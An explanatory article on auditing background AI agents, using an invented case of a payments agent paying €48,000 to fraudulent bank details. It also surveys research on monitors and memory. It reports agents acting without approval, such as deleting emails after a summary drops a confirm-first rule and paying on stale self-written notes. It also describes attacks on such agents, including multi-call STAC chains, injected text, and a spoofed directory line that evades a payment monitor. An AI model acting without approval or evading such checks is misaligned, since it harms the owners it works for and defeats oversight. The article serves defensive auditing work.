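# Auditing AI systems that act without a user prompt

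## What is an ambient AI system, and what does it mean to audit one?

An ambient AI system runs in the background and acts in response to a trigger other than a user's message, such as an incoming email, a change in a database, a sensor reading, a time of day, or a message from another program. Someone gives the system a general order at set-up, called the standing instruction, and it acts on that order repeatedly, perhaps for months, without anyone requesting the individual actions. Most ambient systems are AI agents, programs in which a large language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) chooses actions and other software carries them out. Auditing such a system means using evidence to work out what it did, whether it had permission, and who is accountable for its actions.

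In January 2025, the chief executive of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, defined ambient agents as those that "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly" (Chase, 2025, *Introducing ambient agents*). He also required that human messages not be the only trigger and that several agents be able to run at the same time. A clock counts as a trigger too, since many of these agents run on a schedule to check for new events. The older phrase "ambient intelligence" is broader. United Nations University's *Why the Need for Governing Ambient Intelligence Has Never Been More Urgent* uses it for surroundings full of sensors, including the walls, furniture and clothing.

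### One run, step by step

In an invented example, a manufacturer has an agent that monitors its supplier mailbox and has a standing instruction to keep supplier records current and pay invoices when they are due. At 02:10 one night, an email arrives with new bank details for a supplier. The agent finds a note it wrote three weeks earlier, which lists the supplier as "confirmed by phone". It then changes the bank record and pays €48,000 without anyone asking it to.

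The email is the trigger. The harness, which is the ordinary program code around the language model, picks up the new message and starts a run. The model does nothing between runs. In a large company, the message may first pass through a streaming platform such as Apache Kafka, which keeps a durable feed of events that agents can subscribe to. *Architecting Cloud-Native Ambient Agents* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, recommends this design.

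Next the harness gathers the context, which is all the text the model will work from: the standing instruction, the email, the supplier's entry in the accounts, and the results of a search of the agent's memory, including the old note. The model then produces more text, including a tool call, which is a request to outside software to do something. The harness passes this request, to replace one account number with another, to the accounting system and returns the result to the model, which makes a second call, for the payment. Then the harness stores a trace of what happened, perhaps as another note, and the run ends.

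*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle with three equations. At step t, the agent uses its context cₜ to build a picture of the situation, zₜ = R(cₜ). It then samples an action from a probability distribution that depends on both the picture and the context, aₜ ~ π(· | zₜ, cₜ). Finally, it updates the context with the action and any new observations, cₜ₊₁ = U(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). Because the action is sampled, the same email might have led to a different result on another night. And because each action enters the next context, the system partly writes its own input. A self-generated data pathway is a route by which information the system wrote feeds into its later actions. The phone note reached the model through such a pathway.

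The harness also changes how a model behaves. Oh and colleagues tested 23 pairings of model and harness in a simulated setting. When they moved Claude Opus 5 from the Claude Code harness to OpenClaw, its score for timing work sensibly rose by 21.1%, while its agreement with users about how far to go without asking fell by 3.8%. An auditor who knows only which model a company uses therefore knows rather little about the system.

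### Chatbots, fixed rules and single tasks

A chatbot also has a model and a harness, but it works only in response to messages, and each message stays in the log beside the reply. In *Ambient Agents and the New Agent Inbox*, a talk published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Chase described what changes when no message starts the work. Thousands of agents can run at once, and they can take far longer and make many more tool calls because nobody is waiting at a screen. Users also need a new kind of inbox, because the agents run without their knowledge.

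Fixed if-then automation, like an ambient system, starts when an event triggers it. A mail rule might forward every message with "invoice" in the subject line to the accounts department, and anyone who reads the rule can predict which messages it will forward. In an ambient system, the event starts a model, and what happens next depends on how the model handles the text it receives, including text written by strangers.

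An ambient system is harder to distinguish from an agent given a single task. A programmer can ask a coding agent to fix a fault, and the agent may then make hundreds of tool calls on its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents from public information. It places Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, among the most autonomous because the user cannot easily steer it after submitting a query until it finishes. In both cases, though, a known person's request started the work. An ambient agent that only flags important emails has far less autonomy, but no such request starts its work. Autonomy and the absence of a request are separate properties, and it is the absence of a request that makes an action harder to trace.

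### Where people come in

Chase said in the same talk that "ambient does not mean fully autonomous". He accompanied his 2025 definition with three ways for an agent to involve a human, which he illustrated with his own email assistant. The agent can notify him, for example by flagging a document that needs a signature, which it can't provide. It can question him, for example by asking whether he wants to go to a conference, because its instructions don't determine the answer. It can also submit an action for review, for example by drafting an email for him to approve, edit or send back with comments.

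Any of the three would have changed what happened that night at the manufacturer. A notification would have left the new bank details for a clerk to deal with in the morning. A question would have gone to someone who knows the supplier. A review would have held both the change and the payment until a person approved them. Chase said a company would want a person to approve refunds, "definitely when it starts", which leaves open when that approval can stop.

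Early research on agents that take the initiative kept the user in the loop by design. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict from a user's keystrokes, browsing and other events what help, if any, the user might want next. The agent carried out a task only after the user accepted it, so the acceptance served as a request. The best model scored 66.47% on F1, a measure that penalises both unwanted offers and missed needs.

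By September 2026, Oh and colleagues treated acceptance as one design choice among several. They define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour "without an explicit request" and distinguish three depths of intervention. An agent can prepare material without showing it to the user, suggest a step for review, or carry out the step without further confirmation. They then measured how often agents chose the depth that a simulated user preferred, over scenarios lasting seven to ten simulated days. Claude Opus 5 matched the preference most often, at 52.4% of the time, while the other models scored between 39% and 51%. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but this seems to explain at most part of the low match rates. When GPT 5.6-Sol was given increasing amounts of reasoning, its task score rose from 50.0 to 58.9 while its scores on trust levelled off.

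The same researchers asked 30 people to read logs of agents at work. In one log, a user tells an agent twice to get confirmation before adding anything to the calendar. On the fourth day, the agent correctly books a study session in a free slot, but doesn't ask first. Across the logs, a lapse of this kind after good behaviour lowered trust by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, and a return to good behaviour raised it by only 1.27. AI models used as judges rated the agents far more leniently. They gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 4.72 out of 5 for understandability, and their trust ratings mostly followed how well an agent did the task. A company that relies on such a judge to check its agents could miss actions taken without the human approval they needed.

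### Kinds in use in 2026

Scheduled assistants are the simplest kind of ambient AI system. ChatGPT users can set up tasks that recur, or that check for a change and report only when they find one. *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub* (Tarre, 2026) reports that no task runs more than once an hour and that even the top plans allow only 15 active tasks. The tasks can search connected apps and retain information from earlier runs, but they run at intervals and cannot be triggered by events.

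Always-on personal agents go further. OpenAI introduced its version, Dots, on 29 September 2026. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser. When it has no task, it does research in the background through the user's connected apps. OpenAI restricts it to reading in that mode, so it cannot send messages or change anything, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. When assigned work, a Dot can act within rules the user sets, but it needs explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data. OpenAI's own tests still found some moderately serious cases of Dots exceeding their authority, though no severe ones, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Dots can act on your behalf*.

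Meta's rival agent, Muse, keeps running after the user closes the app, and Meta describes it as proactive, according to International Business Times Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Meta Muse, the AI Agent*. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had 10.9 million downloads in the six weeks after its launch on 8 September, and 2.5 million daily users by 16 October. Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026), which reports these estimates, describes an agent that carries out tasks at the user's request. The figures therefore indicate how many people have such an agent, but they provide very little information about how often it acts unasked.

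The payments agent belongs to a third kind, event-driven business agents. Staufer and colleagues found six products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, whose agents can start when an email arrives or a database changes and finish without human involvement. For two of the six, IBM watsonx and n8n, they found no documented way to stop an agent. Another product, HubSpot's Breeze, requires approval for actions by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run without it.

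Ambient clinical note-takers are a borderline case under the definition. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the entry for the patient's record, which the clinician should then correct and sign. A person usually starts the recording, but nobody tells the software what to write. It drafts the entry from what the clinician and patient say to each other.

Surveys of business use mostly count all agents, regardless of what triggers them, and their results vary with the question asked. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents reported at least experimenting with agents. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* reports that organisations with more than 1,000 employees run 12 agents on average. That figure comes from a survey of 1,050 IT decision-makers by Deloitte and Salesforce, which sells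 agents.

Permission to act alone is rarer, or at least less consistent. The IT services company TCS surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries and found that 10% of organisations let agents make decisions across several business functions without a person's agreement, as reported in Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*. Plumb (2026) reports a much higher figure, 56%, in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, but that August survey covered only organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. It counted both those that let agents make certain changes to live computer systems and those that plan to within a year. The figure was 75% in July, and such a steep drop in one month may reflect who answered as much as any change of policy.

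### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between auditing, auditability and accountability. Auditing is the process of reconstructing a system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Auditability is a property of systems that produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to do that work. Accountability is the goal, which the paper defines as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied and to assign responsibility for violations.

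That last definition is weaker than the usual meaning of accountability, which is that an identifiable person or body must explain an action and can face consequences for it. An auditor might trace the €48,000 to a fault in the memory search without anyone having to answer for it. United Nations University's article calls for something close to the usual meaning, in which developers, operators and data custodians are answerable and there is a means of redress when a system fails.

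Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, but this is only half right under the fuller definition of accountability. Explanations depend on evidence, but consequences do not, since the manufacturer could dismiss its head of finance over the payment without a single log entry. A system can also be auditable without anyone being accountable for it, if it has flawless logs but no owner.

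Companies may also share responsibility. The provider is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the deployer, here the manufacturer, is the one that uses it. Staufer and colleagues observe that when businesses use tools to assemble their own agents, neither side can fully see what the other contributed. Inside the manufacturer, the inquiry might be handled by internal audit, which tests an organisation's controls independently of management and reports to the board. Internal audit would begin with the agent register, if there is one, which lists every running system with its owner, purpose, permissions and expiry date.

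After that it would need action records, which are log entries that each hold enough detail to reconstruct one action. For the change of bank details, that means at least the email, the old and new account numbers, the time and the note. It would also need the note's provenance, meaning a record of where the note came from and how it has changed since. Suppose company policy requires a call to a known number before any change of bank details. The note reads "confirmed by phone" but omits the number, the caller and the subject of the call. Nian and colleagues would class the result of checking the rule against this record as undecidable, rather than as compliance or a violation. Other log entries can't settle the question while the fields the rule depends on are missing.

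## Why is an action nobody requested harder to trace?

When a clerk asks for a payment, an auditor can compare the payment with the request. Nobody requested the €48,000 that the manufacturer's agent sent at night, so the auditor has to work from an email from a stranger, a standing instruction and the agent's own note. None of them shows that anyone at the company wanted the bank details changed.

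*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much a missing request hinders tracing. Experts marked the step at which failure became inevitable in 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and AI models then tried to find that step. With complete logs, the best method that only read logs succeeded 30% of the time. The success rate fell to 17% when the researchers removed the inputs to each step and the general description of the run, both of which normally include the task instruction. This removed much more than the instruction, including messages between agents, so the drop is probably larger than losing the request alone would cause. The models also had the correct answer to each task, which an ambient system's auditor rarely has. Without that answer, the success rate was only 26% even with complete logs.

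### Instructions that outlive their purpose

Without a request, an auditor can turn to the agent's standing instruction, but that instruction becomes outdated. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent "stores the instruction, not the purpose". The agent also keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. Suppose a finance manager told an agent to keep supplier records current when the company had forty suppliers and she knew them all. Two years later, the company has four hundred suppliers and she works elsewhere. The agent still follows her instruction, but the auditor can't ask her whether "current" was meant to cover bank details.

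Evidence on how often this happens is thin. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents, while only a fifth had a set procedure for retiring old ones. The survey was done for a vendor of control tools, and Rosenbacke and colleagues advise treating it as rough. The 82% figure also concerns unapproved agents, which are a different problem from approved agents with stale instructions. The lack of a retirement procedure is more relevant, because without one nobody has a fixed occasion to reread an agent's instructions.

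### Combined triggers and chains of agents

Now suppose that the email at 02:10 led the agent only to change the bank details, and that a scheduled run at 06:00 paid an invoice that was due. The email run moved no money, and the payment run used the account number on file. An auditor who starts from the payment finds that it was triggered by a schedule and sees nothing wrong with the run. To find the fault, she has to discover that the email run changed the supplier record before the payment run read it.

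The evidence for this difficulty is indirect. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) discusses STAC, a collection of attacks that each consist of several tool calls. Every call but the last looks harmless, and the attacks succeed more than 90% of the time. Someone designed those sequences to do harm, whereas triggers in an ambient system can combine by accident. Checking one call at a time would miss the problem in either case, and an ambient system can also spread the calls over several runs.

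An action is also harder to trace when it passes through several agents. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent may receive a vague goal and delegate parts of it to other agents. If the mailbox agent asks a separate payments agent to pay, a message from another program triggers the payments agent. When each log names only the immediate sender, the auditor has to work back through every system, and one missing log can hide who or what started the work.

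*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. It treats handoffs between agents as a separate thing to log, because a record of one agent's model and tool calls doesn't capture them. Permissions are also separate, because an agent's name in a log doesn't show what it was allowed to do.

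Mistakes can also pass from one agent to the next. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly works out that Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later steps carry the mistake into the final answer. An auditor who looks only at the last agent to repeat the mistake will blame the wrong agent.

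### Errors without a witness

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user can object in the next message, and the log then holds the objection beside the error. An ambient system's error goes unnoticed until someone encounters its effects. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a conventional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently, and the consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

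This difficulty is a matter of degree. Someone who gives a coding agent a day's work isn't watching it either, though they will presumably come back for the result. Even when people are watching, they may not understand what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from agents under test but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

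### Decisions not to act

Suppose a supplier emails to warn that criminals have taken over its mailbox, and the agent does nothing. You can't tell why from a log of tool calls, because it has no entry whether the email never reached the harness, the run crashed, or the model read the warning and treated it as unimportant. Users of ChatGPT's scheduled tasks that report only when something changes face a similar problem, since the lack of a report can mean either that nothing changed or that the task missed a change.

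Most methods for auditing agents start from actions. Kekatos and colleagues, for example, test rules that require approval before a risky action, and such a rule can raise an alarm only when an action occurs. Chen and colleagues have a way to assign blame for an omission. If one agent makes a mistake and a second agent, assigned to catch it, lets it through, their method places the decisive failure at the second agent's step. But this works because the log records that agent's turn.

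The harness therefore needs to record every run, including those that end without a tool call. Someone also has to specify what the agent should have done. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that log records list the agent's active obligations, so that a monitor can detect any that remain unmet. That would help with a duty such as "pay this invoice by Friday", but much less with the hacked mailbox, unless someone had written down that the agent must pass on such warnings.

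### The case for easier tracing

There is a good argument that ambient systems should be easier to trace, because a trigger can be logged exactly, whereas a person's request is an imperfect record of what they wanted and people forget what they meant. The harness can copy a triggering email word for word, with its sender and arrival time, and a durable event feed can keep the original even if the agent fails.

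A standing instruction is a document that an auditor can read before anything goes wrong, trace to whoever approved it, and compare with every action taken under it. By contrast, an auditor reviewing a chatbot that handles a thousand requests has to interpret a thousand separate intentions.

An investigator who has the exact trigger can also rerun the event on a copy of the system, though this may help only modestly. When Chen and colleagues let an AI investigator rerun failed tasks from suspect points and test its theories, it found the decisive step 33.3% of the time, compared with 30.3% from the logs alone.

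The argument is stronger on what started a run than on whether anyone wanted the result. A perfect copy of the 02:10 email doesn't show whether the company wanted a stranger's message to change a bank account, and the instruction to "keep supplier records current" arguably permits it. An auditor could learn from a clearer rule what its author wanted, but the software might not stop the agent from breaking that rule. Shah and Kathrotia cite research on instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

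A well-run ambient system could therefore record how each run began better than a chatbot does, even though auditors would have a worse standard for judging the result. The owner could partly fix this by writing one sentence about what the agent is for.

### How often can anyone find the faulty step?

Failure attribution means finding which agent caused a failure, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) established the field with a benchmark called Who&When, which contains logs of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these logs, 126 come from small teams that an algorithm assembled, and average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and average about 52 steps.

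The benchmark defines the responsible step as the earliest decisive mistake in a failed run. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent taken a correct action at that step and the later steps adjusted to it. This definition was hard to apply even for people. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three methods with GPT-4o as the judge. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. Going step by step identified the responsible step most often, in 14.2% of cases, while random guessing would have averaged about 11.6% across the two parts of the benchmark. Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent most often, in 53.5% of cases. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130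 steps, all three methods found almost none of the responsible steps.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) gave models the broader task of finding every error in a log and naming its type. The 148 logs contain 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% overall for getting both location and type right, with 18% on logs of research tasks and 5% on logs of software repair. Three of the eight models could not process the software logs because the logs exceeded their input limits. All eight models are now well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

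Scores on Who&When, at least, have risen a lot. Guo and colleagues reported in October 2026 that their system found the responsible step in 54.0% of the short logs and 31.0% of the Magentic-One logs, without seeing the correct answers to the tasks. It checks whether each agent properly used the information it received. But most of the improvement since 2025 seems to come from a better judge model. Theirs scored 50.0% and 24.1% just by reading the whole log, while GPT-4o had scored 13.5% and 3.5% with the same basic approach. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that another system reached 50.0% for steps and 72.3% for agents by first filtering out irrelevant detail.

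The search is also requiring less computation, which matters for systems that produce logs all day. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, tested a method that follows handoffs backwards from the final result. They used Who&When and a second set of 1,140 failures with logs averaging 156 steps. In their main tests, the method beat the most accurate rival by 1.84% to 3.26% while processing 66% to 90% less text.

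Much higher scores have come from tests on errors that researchers planted. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) located 90.86% of the planted errors in Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark. The same method located only 27.06% when they trained and tested it on natural failures collected by Chen's team.

Planted errors can leave clues that natural ones don't. In 811 of the Who&When Pro runs, the log included a ledger of the lead agent's instructions. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of these runs, the planted error was the only event that didn't match its ledger entry, and they removed the ledger before testing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also lists such cues among the benchmark's limitations. For long logs of natural failures, a success rate of around 30% is more realistic.

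All these tests cover agents in general, and they give the investigator advantages that an ambient system may not. Every case in Who&When includes the user's question, and every run is already known to have failed. In an ambient system, someone first has to notice a problem and decide what success would have been. Until then, Z(τ) is undefined and no step can count as decisive. The cause may also lie outside the log being examined, for example if the manufacturer's trouble began with the phone note from three weeks earlier.

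The three original methods were poor at explaining individual failures, but all of them correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures overall. An auditor with hundreds of runs under one standing instruction might find a weak component this way, even if they couldn't explain any particular payment.

### Missing approvals and times

An auditor needs to find the faulty step and determine whether the agent had permission. Kekatos and colleagues tested whether existing logs are enough to determine permission. Without rerunning any agents, they replayed the logs through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against rules about what must have happened earlier. One rule, □∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)), requires that someone has approved every destructive action a before an agent takes it. Similar rules covered payments, sending data out, switching off protections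 and changing device settings.

The logs almost never contained the approvals that the rules required. None of the 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, a test of whether text planted in emails and other data can hijack an agent, contained one. Approvals appeared in 6 of STAC's 483 attack chains and in 2 of 571 records from R-Judge, a collection of safe and unsafe agent behaviour. All three collections recorded the order of events but had no real timestamps, so a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" could not be checked.

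The monitor had no approvals to find, so it could only react to risky types of action. In AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, it flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. On banking tasks, it flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs because the agent's job was to pay people.

More context reduced false alarms about payments. When the researchers flagged a payment only if its recipient had never appeared in earlier account data, false alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could defeat this check by planting one line that looked like a directory entry, which cleared 94% of the payments the rule would have flagged. The researchers stopped this attack by trusting a recipient only if the name came back in response to a lookup the agent had made. Ambient systems particularly need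 a safeguard like this because a stranger's text can start a run.

These were benchmark logs, and a company's own logs may be better. AgentDojo has only one user message per run, at the start, so nobody can approve anything the agent later proposes. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. Users wrote about seven messages per run, and 52.5% of the runs contained an approval before the change. The other collections therefore had few approvals largely because of how their designers set up the interaction.

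The harness can easily record the time of each tool call, but an approval has to come from a person. An ambient run has no user messages by default, so its log can contain an approval only if the designer makes the agent stop at some point and wait for someone to answer.

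## What happens when the system acts on data it created itself?

The manufacturer's agent had what looked like an approval in its memory, the words "confirmed by phone", but the agent had written those words itself. Ambient systems depend heavily on text they wrote in earlier runs, because nobody explains the background at the start of a new one.

A system can feed its own output back to itself in several ways. An agent saves memory notes in one run and retrieves them in another. Many harnesses also have a model merge old notes into fewer, shorter ones (consolidation). When a long run nears the limit on how much text the model can take in, the harness replaces the older text with a summary (compaction). An agent that delegates work writes a message to a sub-agent, which may have no other information about the job. An agent with access to a scheduler can create its own future trigger by scheduling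 a task, such as "pay this supplier on Friday". AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection regulator, describes another way, in which an agent refines its own working instructions based on past interactions.

Companies may have no rules for the data their AI systems create. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes seven states of information: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. It argues that traditional data governance covers only the first. For example, a manufacturer could have careful rules for storing a supplier's email but none for the note its agent writes about that email.

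### How the phone note lost its origin

Suppose that three weeks before the payment, someone using the supplier's name emailed to say that the supplier's bank details would soon change and that the accounts department had confirmed this by phone. No such call took place. The agent changed nothing that day, but it saved a note: "Sender says change of bank details confirmed by phone." The note correctly attributed the false claim to the sender.

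That night, a scheduled job merged the agent's notes on each supplier into a single entry, and the model shortened this note to "confirmed by phone". This removed the words "sender says", which were the only sign that the claim came from outside the company. When the harness retrieved the entry on the night of the payment, the model treated a stranger's claim as something the company knew.

After the payment, the agent might well save another note recording that it had paid the supplier at the new account. On its next run, it would find the account number in the company's own records, along with a successful payment to that account. The check on unfamiliar recipients that Kekatos and colleagues tested would probably let the second payment through.

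Shah and Kathrotia call each movement of text between an agent's context, history, memory and surroundings a transfer, and describe three ways it can fail. A transfer can let in unchecked content, as when the agent saved the stranger's claim without verifying it. It can lose information when it rewrites content, as when the merge dropped "sender says". Or it can restore an earlier state only partly. For example, if the manufacturer corrected the bank record but left the agent's notes in place, the agent could make the same change again.

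Information is hard to verify when an agent saves it to memory. A coding agent can run tests before it saves a solution, but no program can test a note saying that a supplier phoned. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and later recalled them on other websites. Notes that were true when saved can also do harm once they are out of date. In another study they cite, after earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added to their memories did worse than agents with no memory.

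### Merged memories

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model does what the nightly merge did to the phone note. They wrote 350 pairs of customer-service histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a fact or decision directly, while in the other, the same claim comes from a source that can't authorise its later use, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. Seven models then turned the histories into memories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory products.

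In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least one memory lost its source's limits on how it could be used. For example, some memories recorded a third party's report as a fact about the user, or an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision.

All but one combination failed, meaning that they dropped a claim's limits in at least one of 350 cases. The exception omitted all 350 claims. On average, the models omitted the claim in 74.0% of cases, kept it without its limits in 17.8%, and kept it with its limits in 8.2%. The 17.8% figure is misleading because it is a share of all cases, including those where the claim was omitted. Among the claims that the models kept, about two in three lost their limits.

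A further test measured whether models act on such memories. When nothing in a memory indicated its source, the models took a forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the matching permitted action in 49.4%, so the real source made almost no difference. Stating the source in the memory's wording lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label that specified what the memory could authorise lowered it to 2.7%, without reducing permitted actions.

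Those labels were correct by design, but a real system has to predict them. Zhan and colleagues therefore tested the whole process, with one model writing and using the memories and another predicting the labels. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the agent completed as many permitted tasks as before.

This is the most encouraging result on self-generated data so far, but it is harder to apply to an ambient system. The test allowed actions to be authorised by a user's statement but not by text from a tool. An ambient run has no user by default, and emails reach the agent through a tool. The same policy would have prevented the phone note from justifying the payment, but it would also have excluded most of what the agent remembers. The manufacturer would have to decide which sources, such as its own purchasing system, count as authoritative, or have a person approve nearly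 everything.

### Summaries of long histories

When a harness summarises a long history, the summary can omit limits a person placed on the agent. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. They based the test on a reported incident in which an agent started deleting its owner's inbox despite an instruction to confirm first. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing while it had the full history. The harness then replaced the history with a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue. The agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after the summary, the agent still disobeyed it in 13 sessions.

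They then planted 15 such constraints in long histories of chats, tool use and online research. The summaries kept 17% of them on average, but the results varied widely, and GPT-5.4-mini alone ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. On one set of histories, summaries kept about 90% of the constraints when the history was a tenth as long.

The average probably understates how well the best models do, because most of those tested were smaller open ones. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports on three frontier models doing long research and programming tasks. On one programming benchmark, the first summary dropped about a third of the rules against cheating. But the losses grew with each further summary, which is a problem for an always-on agent that keeps one session going for weeks.

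The same paper explains why ordinary tests can miss this. In most benchmarks the goal stays fixed and the agent's progress is saved in files, so the agent can recover most of what a summary leaves out, but not a constraint that existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

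An ambient system's standing instruction should be fairly safe if the harness reloads the original at the start of every run and after every summary. Later corrections are less safe. If a clerk answers one of the agent's questions with "always call before changing bank details", that rule exists only in the history until someone adds it to the standing instruction.

Wang and colleagues tested a remedy that would cover such replies. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a separate list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, it raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96%. Shah and Kathrotia point to the simpler option of replacing old tool results with placeholders and leaving the rest of the history unedited. In a study they cite, coding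 agents solved as many problems this way as with summaries, and at lower cost.

### Text that survives its deletion

An application can often reject a step that an agent has proposed and delete it from the history. However, the server running the model may keep its calculations on the deleted text in a key-value cache to avoid repeating them. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether this cached data can affect what the agent does next. In their test, the deleted text named an unauthorised recipient for a sensitive document. In 25 of 63 cases, the agent then sent the document to that recipient, although the name appeared nowhere in the request the model received.

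Of the seven open models tested, two failed in all nine of their cases and three never failed. Rebuilding the cache from the approved history prevented every failure. The problem also requires a session that keeps its server state after the deletion, so an ambient system that starts every run afresh would avoid it between runs. The request log would show no sign of the problem, which is worrying for an auditor. Some commercial providers don't reveal what their servers keep, so their customers can't check for the problem directly.

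One of these failures can also lead to another. A very long email could force an early summary, the summary could drop a rule, and the agent could then save a note based on the summary. Shah and Kathrotia describe chains like this, but no single benchmark has yet tested one from end to end.

### A record for every transfer

Most agent logs cover messages to the model and tool calls. In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia proposed that the harness also log every transfer of text. They list eight kinds of transfer: reading something from outside, assembling the context, summarising, writing a memory, merging memories, acting, rolling back and delegating. The list has no separate entry for tasks that an agent schedules for itself. These would presumably appear as an action when the agent sets the task and as part of the context when the task begins.

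Every record has the same six groups of fields. The right-hand column shows what each group might contain for the merge that shortened the phone note.

| Field group | What the harness records | The merge of the phone note |
|---|---|---|
| i | Type of transfer, step, session, time, and a code computed from the previous record, which makes later edits detectable | A merge during the nightly job |
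| ii | What carried out the transfer, the person or body responsible, and any permission or approval, including how often the agent has used it | The model, for the purchasing department, with no approval |
| iii | Identifiers, content codes and labels for the text that went in | The original note, labelled as coming from an unverified email |
| iv | The same details for the text that came out, with pointers to the full text | The entry "confirmed by phone", with its own label |
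| v | Checks and their results, whether each check used a model, duties and user constraints in force, and details specific to this type of transfer | A failed check, because the new entry no longer attributes the claim to the sender |
| vi | For actions and rollbacks, identifiers for the saved state of the surroundings, history and memory, matched to the server's session and cache | Nothing, since a merge is neither an action nor a rollback |

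An auditor could start from the payment and find the entry in the text the model received. Groups iii and iv would let the auditor trace that entry back through the merge to the original note, and then to the email.

Shah and Kathrotia built the recorder and tested it on 240 runs, half of them with planted faults. The six kinds of fault included forged claims about where a text came from, dropped constraints, merged memories that lost their limits, and old approvals reused after a rollback. The full record revealed 98.3% of the faulty runs, with no false alarms, and was equally reliable for identifying the step where the fault began. A log of tool calls alone scored 16.7% on both measures.

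Like other tests on planted errors, this one provides little evidence about natural failures, because the researchers chose faults that their fields could reveal and ran everything in their own software. The drop in performance when they removed fields is more informative. The share of faulty steps found fell to 48.3% without groups iii and iv, to 65.0% without the approvals and server identifiers, and to 83.3% without the details of what each rewrite had changed. The sizes of these drops depend on the mix of planted faults, but they suggest that the links between input and output text contribute most to finding faulty steps. Even so, Shah and Kathrotia advise companies to record tool calls and approvals first, then add those links.

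### Provenance models and labels

The links between input and output text form a provenance record. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a general standard for such records, called PROV, in 2013. Its three core classes are entities (pieces of data), activities (processes that use or produce data) and agents (people or programs responsible for activities). The email, the note and the merged entry are entities. The merge is an activity that used the note and generated the entry. The software that ran the merge is an agent, and the fact that it acted on behalf of someone else, such as the purchasing department, can also be recorded in PROV. Without that link, a program would be the only responsible party in the record.

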